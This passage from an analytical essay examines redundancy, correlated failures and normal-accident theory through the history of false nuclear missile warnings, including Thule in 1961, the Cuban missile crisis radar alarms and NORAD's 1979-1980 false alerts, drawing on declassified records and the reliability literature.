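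Some objections still limit what the first experiment proves. Its programs were no longer than about 1,000 lines, nearly all the programmers had little professional experience, and the result concerns one problem. Knight and Leveson accepted that it might not extend to other programs. They claimed only that engineers should not assume independence when calculating reliability, and that claim has held up well. Cai, Lyu (one of the original critics) and Vouk called the general strength of correlation between faults debatable after a further experiment, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

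The cost of writing several versions of a program long discouraged wider use of N-version programming. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again. It is still uncertain whether the versions would fail independently, perhaps more so if one model writes them all.

### The communications failure of November 1961

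Separate communication routes can share a weakness, just as separate programs can. The American radar station at Thule in Greenland, part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), had two main routes for sending warnings south. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command study, describes both. One used a submarine cable to Newfoundland and then microwave relays through New York, Georgia and Texas. The other bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and on to Labrador, then continued over commercial circuits. This second route became fully operational on 15 September 1961. Both routes ended at Colorado Springs, the site of the air-defence headquarters.

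Ten weeks later, at about 5 a.m. on 24 November, a signal board at Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Omaha showed trouble with the warning radars. Officers knew that an enemy might begin an attack by destroying the radars. They tried to check with Colorado Springs, but those lines were also dead. *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways* (Fryklund, 1962) gave an early account in the *Washington Star*.

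A Soviet attack seemed unlikely because, although the Berlin crisis was under way, intelligence officers had no reports of preparations for a strike. An equipment fault seemed impossible in theory because the system had so many duplicate circuits. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, ordered his alert bombers to the runways without waiting for an explanation. Communications returned after a little more than four minutes, and the bombers never took off.

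The supposedly separate lines had all run through one point, where the fault occurred. Chiles (2014), in *DEFCON Diaries*, places the fault at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road near Colorado Springs and attributes it to a telephone technician's error. Mental Floss attributes it to an overheated motor at a relay station. The disagreement is hard to settle because the Pentagon did not disclose the exact cause in 1962, but the accounts agree that the lines shared a single point of failure. Officials told Fryklund that they had since separated the lines.

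The duplicate circuits failed to prevent the outage and also made it more frightening. Suppose two routes are each out of service for one minute in 1,000. If they fail independently, both are down for about half a minute a year, so silence on both would be very suspicious. If 5 per cent of each route's downtime has a shared cause (a β of 5 per cent), both are down for about 27 minutes a year. Officers who believed the first figure would give too little weight to an innocent explanation.

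Other safeguards remained. Fryklund reported that launched bombers would have turned back unless they received a further order, and that leaders would have had at least two hours to check the alarm. His account relied on officials who wanted to reassure the public, but the procedure left several chances to stop an attack.

### Sagan's argument against redundancy

Scott Sagan argued in a 2004 article on guards at nuclear sites that adding safeguards can make a dangerous system less safe. He described three ways this can happen.

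An extra safeguard can itself introduce a shared cause of failure. Each additional guard, for example, might be an insider who helps the attackers. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, a force of ten has about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one, and a single insider may know how to defeat all the other guards.

Sagan had found a similar danger in the nuclear forces. Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 bomber flying near Thule so that its crew could report whether the radar station was still there. In January 1968 one of these aircraft crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If a bomb had exploded, it could have destroyed the station and ended contact with both the radar and the aircraft meant to check on it, just as a Soviet attack would.

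His second mechanism is shirking, in which people take less care because they expect somebody else to catch the problem. Suppose one officer checking warnings alone overlooks one error in 100. Two officers who check independently and just as carefully would together overlook one in 10,000. If each relaxes because of the other and overlooks one in ten, together they overlook one in 100, the same as the officer working alone. If they relax further, they overlook more errors than that officer would.

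The third is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they have extra protection. A backup that halves the chance of an accident on each flight raises the total number of accidents if commanders then order three times as many flights. Some supporters of N-version programming proposed a similar trade, arguing that voting would allow each program to be less reliable and reduce the cost of checking it. Knight and Leveson cite a suggestion that hobbyists could supply the programs by mail order.

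These mechanisms show that redundancy can backfire, but not how often it does. It backfires when the new risks and the loss of care outweigh the added protection, and there is little data on nuclear forces to measure either the harm or the benefit. Sagan's argument is therefore more useful as a list of things to check before adding a safeguard than as a case against safeguards in general.

### What diverse channels still gain

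The experiments that disproved independence also showed that voting greatly reduced failures. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single program failed on average 700 times per million inputs, while groups of three failed about 40 times. That is a 17-fold improvement, although independent failures would have brought the rate down to about one per million. The result corresponds to a β of roughly 5 or 6 per cent in the beta-factor formula. In the NASA experiment, voting cut failures 30-fold, from 6,000 per million to 200.

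Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, also point to aircraft flight controls and railway signals that have been very reliable in long service. They see some evidence that using diverse programs works better than other methods, such as exhaustively debugging a single program. Their reservation is that this reliability is hard to prove. If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, nobody can claim that both will fail together only once in a million, and measuring how far the pair falls short of that figure is about as hard as testing the whole system.

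The benefit of redundancy also depends on what a system can safely do when its channels disagree. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals in the Gothenburg area of Sweden that turned red whenever two programs gave different results. Stopping a train is usually safe, but a missile-warning network has no such option because withholding a warning could mean missing an attack.

Designers can do better by deliberately choosing how redundant channels differ than by leaving the differences to chance. Hardware engineers look for causes that could disable every channel and change the design to remove them. Pairing satellites with radars applies the same idea.

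Burns and Littlewood develop another approach, which pairs a complex channel with one so simple that it may contain no faults. If the complex channel fails with probability p and the simple one contains a fault with probability q, the pair fails with probability at most p × q. The probabilities can be multiplied because whether the simple channel contains a fault does not depend on the input, so difficult inputs cannot create a correlation between that fault's presence and the complex channel's failures. The formula assumes the worst case, in which a faulty simple channel fails whenever the complex one does.

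If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 per cent chance that the simple one has a fault, the pair fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The 1 per cent is hard to justify because it is a judgment about the quality of the analysis, not a measurable rate. Burns and Littlewood apply the method to computers that must finish tasks before a deadline, and assume that the deadlines are right. If a deadline is too late for the job, both channels can meet it every time and the system will still fail.

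## Why larger systems fail in ways nobody foresaw

If a deadline is set too late, two channels that both meet it will fail together, although neither has broken. Such failures come from the way a system fits together and from circumstances its designers left out, so adding up the failure rates of the parts does not predict them. People who expect more of these failures as systems grow rely on five claims: possible interactions grow much faster than the number of parts; no specification lists every circumstance the system will face; tests cover few of the possible combinations; repairs add new faults; and, in some systems, events follow one another too quickly for anyone to correct an unexpected problem.

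### How fast interactions multiply

A system of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts that can affect each other. Some failures happen only when three or more parts are in particular states at the same moment. If each part has two states, such as on and off, the system has 2ⁿ combinations of states.

| Parts | Pairs | Combinations of states |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 435 | about 1.1 billion |
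| 100 | 4,950 | about 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 10³⁰¹ |

Most of these interactions never occur, and good designers prevent many of the rest. Modular design divides the parts into groups that exchange only a few agreed signals. If 1,000 parts form 100 modules of ten, each module has 45 internal pairs, or 4,500 in all, and the modules form another 4,950 pairs. The total of 9,450 is about a fiftieth of the original number. Borning accepts that this method prevents many of the errors that programmers make when they turn a specification into a program.

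Modular design greatly reduces the number of interactions between parts of a system, but it controls only the ones that designers know about. Modules still share power, cables and computer time, and a fault can spread through any of these. In 1975 a fire in one cable tray at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled many safety systems that were supposed to back one another up. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, was designed to survive any single hardware malfunction. In October 1980, after several years of operation, one malfunction caused a high-priority process to run out of control and take resources that other processes needed, and the whole network collapsed.

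### Specifications, tests and repairs

Gemini V, an American spacecraft, splashed down 100 miles from its target because a programmer had ignored the Earth's motion around the Sun. In 1960, a radar system reported the rising Moon as a missile attack because nobody had considered the Moon when specifying the system. Borning gives both as examples of equipment that worked as specified, but in a situation its designers had described wrongly or left out.

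Designers do not have to foresee every circumstance if the system has a safe response to the ones they miss. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that ships carry lifeboats even though nobody can predict every cause of sinking. Similarly, a lock on a weapon can stay shut when it receives a signal that makes no sense. A warning network has no equally safe response, so this approach works less well there.

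The number of combinations also limits testing. Checking 30 yes-or-no conditions in every combination, at one test a second, would take 34 years. For 60 conditions it would take about 37 billion years. If a fault appears whenever two particular conditions coincide, however, eight well-chosen tests are enough to cover every pair of settings among the 30 conditions. The number of combinations is therefore a much smaller obstacle to finding faults that depend on two or three conditions than to finding faults that need many at once. No choice of tests helps with a condition missing from the list. Borning's main worry was that designers test for the circumstances they anticipate.

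Borning cites an estimate that 20 to 50 per cent of software fixes introduce a new error. If each fix removes one fault and adds a new one with probability q, removing F faults takes F/(1 − q) fixes on average. A program with 100 faults would need 125 fixes if q is 0.2 and 200 if q is 0.5. Repairs still reduce the number of faults at these rates. The estimate is based on programmers' experience several decades ago, and better tools may have lowered the rate since.

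A new fault can be harder to find than the one it replaced. The space shuttle had four main flight computers running the same program, and a fifth running a different one as a backup. Before the first launch, a correction to an earlier timing error left a one in 67 chance that the computers would start up out of step. The fault had an 86 per cent chance of not appearing in ten trial start-ups, and a 22 per cent chance of not appearing even in 100. It appeared at the last minute and delayed the launch. A single computer could not have failed this way, because the fault was in the coordination between the redundant computers.

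### Four reports in November 1956

In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next with little time or slack for anyone to intervene. Borning treated the American and Soviet nuclear forces as a single system, because each side watched the other and might raise its own alert in response. He judged that in calm times human checks could cope with one error, or perhaps a few. In a crisis, officers would be less ready to dismiss a warning as a computer error, and the two forces would become more tightly coupled.

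On the night of 5 November 1956, unrelated events nearly formed such a chain. Britain and France were attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal, and Soviet troops were crushing an uprising in Hungary. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the Soviet government had warned of possible rocket attacks on London and Paris. American military headquarters in Europe then received four reports.

| What the report claimed | What had happened |
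|---|---|
| Unidentified aircraft were flying over Turkey | A flock of swans was flying over Turkey |
| A hundred Soviet MiG-15 fighters were over Syria | A much smaller escort was accompanying Syria's president home from Moscow |
| Someone had shot down a British bomber over Syria | Mechanical trouble had brought the bomber down |
| The Soviet fleet was moving through the Dardanelles | The fleet was on a scheduled exercise |

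Together the reports looked like the start of a Soviet offensive. General Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to President Eisenhower, reportedly feared they might set off NATO's war plan, which then called for a single massive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

The crisis made several of the four reports more likely to arise innocently. Turkey's air force was on alert and looking for intruders, and British aircraft were operating in the region. If each report had a one in five chance of arising innocently on such a night, independently of the others, all four would arise together on one such night in 625. Suppose an officer instead assumed an ordinary night, with a one in 100 chance for each report, and again treated the reports as independent. He would expect all four together once in 100 million nights, or about 270,000 years, and would rule out coincidence.

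A large headquarters also receives many reports, and its staff notice the ones that seem to fit together. They could pick 27,405 different groups of four from thirty reports in a night. The political scientist Paul Bracken, whom Borning quotes, called the episode the first major example of a large warning system creating momentum of its own in a crisis. Nobody launched anything, so the outcome doesn't fully support that description. But the episode does show how separate errors can interact in the minds of the people reading the reports, even when the equipment doesn't connect them.

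### Garwin's calculation of an accidental launch

Richard Garwin's estimate of the risk in his launch plan, which Borning quotes at length, covers one way that a missile might fire by accident. The missile would respond to a secret 20-digit code, and Garwin considered how often lightning or electrical noise might produce that code by chance. He expected less than one candidate signal a year, but to be cautious he also considered 1,000 a minute, or about 526 million a year. With 10²⁰ possible codes, a random signal would match at that rate about once in 190 billion years. Garwin estimated that the risk would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. His design actually required two codes, one to arm the warhead and another to fire the missile.

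The total rate of accidental launches is the sum of the rates for every route:

λ(total) = λ(noise) + λ(equipment faults) + λ(misused codes) + λ(false warnings) + …

Garwin puts the risk from noise at about five in a trillion per year. If the risk from all the other routes together were one in 100,000 per year, a longer code that eliminated the noise risk entirely would reduce the total by less than one part in a million.

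Two incidents with Minuteman missiles illustrate the other routes. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, crews hurrying to ready the first Minuteman at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had no guards to transport the launch equipment and codes, so they put everything in the silo. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation notes that a single operator could then physically have launched the missile. In January 1984, a guidance computer in another Minuteman malfunctioned, and operators received a message that the missile was beginning its launch sequence. Security forces parked a truck on the silo lid. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* reports that the officer in charge later denied that there had been a real risk. However, the procedure of parking a truck on the lid existed because planners did not consider the risk to be zero.

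Garwin knew that somebody might steal a code or bypass the wiring, and replied that his plan would make this little easier than it already was. That is a fair answer to those two risks, but it does not address a genuine order given because of a false warning, a risk that a policy of launching on warning makes more dangerous. Garwin only hoped that such an order would never be given, and proposed launching the missiles unarmed in case it was.

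### Normal accident theory

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the American sociologist Charles Perrow turned concerns like these into a general theory. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that adding more warnings and safeguards cannot make certain systems safe, because their complexity makes failures inevitable. He classified systems by two properties.

The first property is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned and hard-to-see ways. *when accidents are normal*, an essay on the theory, quotes Perrow as describing such interactions as "outside the normal production sequence". One example is a pipe that leaks onto an unrelated electrical panel. In a linear system, parts affect one another mostly in an expected order, so operators can see where a fault began. The second property is tight coupling. Perrow classed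 dams as linear but tightly coupled, and universities as complex but loosely coupled. He placed nuclear plants, aircraft and military early-warning networks in his most dangerous group, systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow also distinguished two kinds of accident. In a component-failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a path the designers had anticipated. In a system accident, several failures interact in a way the designers had not anticipated. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book, explains that each failure may be trivial and have its own backup, so blaming any one of them misses the cause. By calling such accidents "normal", Perrow meant that the system's structure made them inevitable, not that they were frequent.

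Safeguards can contribute to these accidents because they add parts and interactions. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke loose inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster happened during tests of a new safety system.

Perrow did not think better management could solve the problem either. Complex systems need people on the spot who can investigate and improvise, while tightly coupled systems need central control and drilled responses because there is no time to improvise. He believed that no organisation could do both well. He concluded that society should not build systems in the most dangerous group if their accidents would be catastrophic.

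People cannot act on a claim that an accident is inevitable unless they know the accident rate. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary from a US health agency, describes Perrow's theory as holding that a major accident becomes more probable over time whatever safety steps people take. Any system with a constant accident rate above zero will eventually have an accident. At a rate of one accident per 100 years, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 39 per cent, while at one per 10,000 years it is 0.5 per cent. Perrow's theory gives reasons to think that the rate is above zero and that designers will underestimate it, but it does not supply the rate.

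### The case from aircraft carriers

American aircraft carriers seemed to do what Perrow thought impossible. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, followed two of them through training and across the Pacific. Crews launched and landed jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and live bombs. Nearly the whole crew changed about every 40 months. Probably no one in the Navy knew every task involved, and much of the knowledge existed only as practice on board. Yet serious accidents were much rarer than these conditions would suggest. The researchers' work on carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids became the basis of the high-reliability school.

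The best evidence from Rochlin and colleagues concerned the cables that stop an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. Crews set four engines for the weight of each aircraft. If they set them too heavy, the cable can tear off the aircraft's hook, and if they set them too light, the aircraft can roll off the deck into the sea. Separate teams set the engines by hand in different compartments, while up to a dozen people monitor the settings over the ship's communication lines for anything out of place. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had made 250,000 of these landings, with about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. By the rule of three, that record gives an upper bound of three such errors per million settings. Experienced chiefs recalled six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in 20 years, and from this the researchers estimated a rate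 of about one in a million.

They attributed the result to several practices. Crews trained constantly, partly because people kept leaving. Newcomers questioned old routines while long-serving petty officers defended them, which guarded against complacency. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior, and was not punished for being wrong. The Navy remained a strict hierarchy on paper, but during flight operations people of different ranks negotiated and corrected one another, a mixture of central and local control that Perrow had ruled out.

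Dulac and colleagues reply that carriers and air traffic control do not belong to Perrow's dangerous group. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors that barely interact, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. In peacetime, a carrier can delay or divert flights. Its sailors also have authority only to stop a landing, and the rules for doing so are fairly simple. Dulac and colleagues add that the accident rate for carrier landings is high compared with many other dangerous activities, so the impressive figure for one task should not be used to judge the whole ship. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on the same research, concedes that the units it examined were parts of larger organisations and did not necessarily represent them.

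The critics' argument also has a weakness. Rochlin and colleagues described aircraft carriers as tightly coupled, but Dulac and colleagues, after considering the carriers' safety record, call them loosely coupled. Perrow provided no independent scale for measuring complexity or coupling, so his defenders can answer any counterexample by reclassifying it as a safer type of system. A fair test would have to classify each system before looking at its accidents.

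### Sagan's test and the alarms of October 1962

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tested the two theories against the record of American nuclear forces. These forces seemed a hard test for Perrow's theory because they had strict discipline, many backups and leaders who feared an accident, and no accident with their weapons had ever caused a nuclear explosion. High-reliability theorists would expect the records to show few serious incidents, with backups catching errors and commanders learning from them, whereas Perrow would expect unforeseen interactions, some of them caused by the safeguards.

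Sagan's evidence included radar alarms from the Cuban missile crisis. The main American warning radars faced north towards the Soviet Union, so the air force quickly turned three other radars towards Cuba. The one at Moorestown, New Jersey, was the most dependable, and those at Laredo, Texas, and Thomasville, Alabama, were meant to back it up. On 26 October a Titan II missile launched from Florida alarmed the operators at Moorestown until they could plot its course. It was a routine test, but nobody had thought to tell them about it. Commanders ordered only afterwards that radar sites be told of test launches.

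Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown reported a missile from Cuba that would land 18 miles west of Tampa at 9:02. They had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. When they rechecked the data, it seemed to confirm the attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The neighbouring radars that could have contradicted them were not operating. The office that normally warned them about passing satellites had been given other work because of the crisis, according to a Nuclear Age Peace Foundation list that draws on Sagan. Officers realised the alarm was false when no explosion followed.

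At 5:26 that afternoon, operators at Laredo, a backup station that had just begun work, mistook another satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD thought the message came from Moorestown, the main station, so it trusted the message more. Moorestown did not correct the mistake. Again, no explosion followed. The National Security Archive notes that false warnings from the crisis remained virtually unknown for a long time.

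Other incidents involved a security alarm and a missile test. On 25 October a guard at Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm, which automatically triggered alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun, and a car had to race onto the runway to stop them. The next day, crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched a test missile on schedule, although the base had fitted its other missiles with nuclear warheads. Soviet observers could not have known that the launch was a test. Sagan identifies the missile as an Atlas, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), while the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation calls it a Titan.

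Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. The incidents support its account of how trouble starts. On the morning of 28 October, a routine test, a satellite, idle radars and a reassigned office combined in a way that nobody had planned for, and the crisis had caused some of these conditions. The incidents are weaker evidence that disaster was inevitable. None of the alarms led to a launch, and in both radar alarms officers had enough time to wait to see whether there was an explosion, which the high-reliability school can count as success. Sagan was also looking for dangerous incidents, and a collection of them does not show how often the same safeguards worked without leaving a record. His findings are strongest as evidence that a clean record does not prove safety.

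### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment with 27 missile-defence programs, objects that both schools confuse reliability with safety. She calls a component "reliable" if it does what its specification requires. The high-reliability school expects no accident if every component is reliable, and Perrow's theory also starts with failures. But *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) describes accidents in which nothing failed.

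The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its legs produced brief, false signals of touchdown as they unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, and the legs were working normally. As programmed, the software treated the signals as a landing and switched off the engines while the spacecraft was still above the surface. In another case, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile, as a planned test required. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a better-placed missile, as it was designed to do, and that missile was live. Apparently nobody involved knew about this feature.

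More reliable or duplicate parts would not have prevented either accident. Leveson's explanation is that safety depends on how parts interact, whereas the usual calculations examine each part separately and combine the results. This method works if the parts act independently, behave the same in the system as they do alone, have no feedback loops between them, and have interactions that engineers can examine two parts at a time. She argues that modern systems often don't meet these conditions.

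Leveson proposes setting limits that the whole system must obey, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and then designing equipment, procedures and management to enforce them. Dulac and colleagues, including Leveson, think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered redundancy almost the only way to improve safety. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen its coupling. Leveson credits the lack of nuclear losses mainly to simple, conservative engineering, while Sagan saw more danger and more luck. Both explanations may be right, because simple locks on weapons may have prevented nuclear explosions while the more complex warning and command systems came closer to failing.

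### Failures beyond the knowledge of their time

Leveson hopes that better analysis can uncover dangerous interactions in advance. The sociologist John Downer thinks that some will always go undetected, because every design and test rests on assumptions about how the world works, and some of these are false even though there is good reason to believe them. He calls accidents caused by such assumptions epistemic accidents. His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its roof over Hawaii in 1988. Engineers had expected a crack to open a small flap that would release the cabin pressure safely. Instead, many tiny fatigue cracks joined together and the roof tore away. Downer argues that experts at the time could not reasonably have foreseen this.

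This theory is easy to overuse. Moonrise was predictable in 1960, and the people running the Moorestown radar could have obtained the satellite's orbit. Those were failures to apply existing knowledge, which better organisation might have prevented. Engineers can also learn more from epistemic accidents than from Perrow's. A rare coincidence of small failures may never recur, but a false assumption affects every copy of a design, and engineers can correct it once an accident has exposed it.

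Downer uses this difference to explain why modern airliners are so safe. They are complex and tightly coupled, yet in recent years they have averaged fewer than one fatal accident per million flights. If complexity alone determined how often systems fail, this record would be strong evidence against Perrow. Downer argues that manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and investigators study the accidents and near misses so that the industry can correct the whole fleet. This experience, more than analysis before the first flight, has made airliners reliable.

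Telephone exchanges are another counterexample. American engineers designed electronic exchanges to be out of service for no more than two hours in 40 years, and telephone networks came to work nearly all the time. Still, in January 1990 a faulty software update allowed a recovering AT&T exchange to crash its neighbours, which crashed others as they recovered, and about half of the company's long-distance calls failed for nine hours. But the damage was lost calls, and engineers could find the error because the network was in constant use.

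Frequent use therefore explains much of the success of both counterexamples. A stronger challenge to Perrow would be a complex, tightly coupled system that had changed often and seen little real use, yet worked correctly on a long series of demands. Weapons on standby meet too few demands to provide that evidence easily. Even the high-reliability researchers tied their findings to regular practice. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks, the researchers saw the risks to its crew and equipment rise. Rochlin and colleagues warned that a carrier is not a passive weapon that can sit on a shelf until someone needs it.

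## False alarms in missile warning since 1960

Missile warning networks are used far more often than the weapons they support. Their sensors constantly detect missile tests, satellites and natural sources of heat, and officers must decide in each case whether an attack has begun. Every publicly recorded warning of a nuclear missile attack has been false. Some began when a sensor detected a real object or flash of light. In others, no sensor had detected anything, and a computer or operator that came after the sensors in the network put the attack on the screen.

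### What the conference counts include

After the alarms of June 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated how often American duty officers held Missile Display Conferences, the lowest of the three levels of conference. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) counted 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, nearly seven a day. Officers held another 147, about two a week, on detections of possible threats to North America.

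Most of these conferences did not involve malfunctions. Every routine one followed either a physical event that a sensor had detected or a change in a sensor's position or settings that might produce odd readings. Other heat sources in the atmosphere and on the ground can give off patterns like those of a burning rocket.

Defense Secretary Brown told President Jimmy Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that duty officers also conferred on about 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year. They dismissed most of these quickly because the missiles were flying in harmless directions.

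The routine count leaves out false data that NORAD's own computers and communications equipment generated. NORAD kept no record of these errors before June 1980, and its spokesmen told the senators that the errors might happen two or three times a year.

NORAD's published yearly series runs to 1984.

| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 |
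| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 |
| 1984 | 2,988 | 153 |

The number of routine conferences more than doubled in 1980. Worse equipment could have caused the increase, but so could new sensors, more Soviet tests or a stricter rule about when to confer, and the totals do not separate these causes.

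Few detections reached the next level, the Threat Assessment Conference. Senators Hart and Goldwater list four in the 18 months they cover: 3 October 1979, 9 November 1979, 15 March 1980 and 3 June 1980. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress, adds a fifth on 6 June 1980. The senators' count is probably right, because *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written on 6 June, records that officers kept that day's alarm below this level.

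### Real objects mistaken for missiles

On 5 October 1960, the new early-warning station at Thule reported a missile attack when its radar detected the rising Moon. A radar works out an object's distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. Suppose it sends a pulse every 40 milliseconds. An echo from 6,000 kilometres away returns just before the next pulse leaves, so the radar can measure distances up to that limit. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds, during which the radar sends some 60 more pulses. If the computer matches the echo to the latest pulse, the Moon appears to be less than 6,000 kilometres away.

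Popular accounts say that NORAD went to its highest level of alert. Officers there doubted the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the United Nations. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a guide to declassified papers on false warnings, says only that the officers quickly understood the warning was false. Engineers then changed the processing to reject echoes from the Moon.

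The alarm of 3 October 1979 also came from a single radar, at Mount Hebo, Oregon, which reported a submarine-launched missile that would come down 150 nautical miles off the coast. At four that morning, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Later that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that he had heard NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" and had wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

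Strictly speaking, the duty officer at the Pentagon should have opened a more urgent conference, code-named NUCFLASH, with Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. NORAD's "high confidence" did not show whether an attack was under way. A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a track with high confidence while accurately tracking a piece of space debris falling to Earth.

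The cause of the Mount Hebo report was harder to establish. Two days later, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that investigators had found no malfunction. A falling Soviet space object now seemed less likely, and the software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. A year later, Hart and Goldwater nevertheless said the cause was a rocket body close to falling out of orbit, without explaining what had settled the question. The radar was an old model, nicknamed the "Fuzzy-7", and the Air Force replaced it with a newer one in California.

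A real missile launch caused a false alarm in March 1980, when Soviet forces fired submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of their training. Early in a flight, radar and satellite data allow only a rough forecast of where a missile will land, and the military calls the area of possible landing points a threat fan. One missile's threat fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Strategic Air Command changed the readiness of its forces, and the president's airborne command post began to taxi. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when officers determined that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

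Auditors at the US General Accounting Office judged that the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 could have been prevented. They accepted that false reports of launches could happen again, because nobody can build a system that covers every exception.

### Test data on the live display, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed an attack by 1,400 Soviet missiles, by the National Security Archive's count. Its computers automatically sent the same picture to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

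Declassified papers point to software testing on the live system as the cause of the false alarm. Engineers were testing a new set of NORAD computers, known as 427M, with a simulated Soviet attack, and the simulation crossed into the regular warning display. In his report to Carter, attached to Odom (1979) in *NORAD False Alarm*, Brown blamed a "test attack scenario" and wrote that nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. GAO also found that test data had entered the online computers, and none of its recommendations concerned mislaid tapes. Newspapers, however, reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the training explanation has persisted. UPI (2019) describes a launch drill that the computers registered as an attack, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* calls the incident "the training tape episode".

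A test tape may still have played a part, since a State Department message to NATO allies referred to the mistaken transmission of part of one. But no evidence shows that an operator picked up the wrong tape, and how the test data entered the live warning system remains unknown. After four months of tests, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure in the device involved, the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

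Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon were able to detect the error because they received some data directly from satellites and radars. Within a minute, they noticed that this data did not match the picture from NORAD. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but working radars detected none. According to Brown, it took less than six minutes to reach a firm conclusion. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, with test data flowing for the first three.

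By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without him on board. Accounts differ on how the nuclear forces responded. Brown told Carter that no nuclear unit had gone to a higher alert, but The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* reports that crews in charge of about 1,000 Minuteman silos were alerted. Brown had better access to the facts but also wanted to reassure the president.

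The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained privately to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Officials in Washington replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply insulting. He wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

NORAD had seen the danger of testing on live equipment and had asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a test centre outside Cheyenne Mountain. The centre began operating in September 1980.

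The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more occasions when test data passed as real. On 5 March 1980, the computer at a radar site that was not yet in service classified a simulated target as a real one. The next day, an operator in Australia followed a mistaken instruction, set a switch to the wrong position and sent out test data as real. NORAD had notified all users 72 hours before the second test and kept a voice line open to them, so they recognised the error at once and did not act on the data.

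### The failed chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These test messages had the same form as a real attack warning, but with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A small computer called a multiplexer took the results from NORAD's main computers, put them into this form and sent them to Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon, the reserve centre in Maryland and Canadian headquarters.

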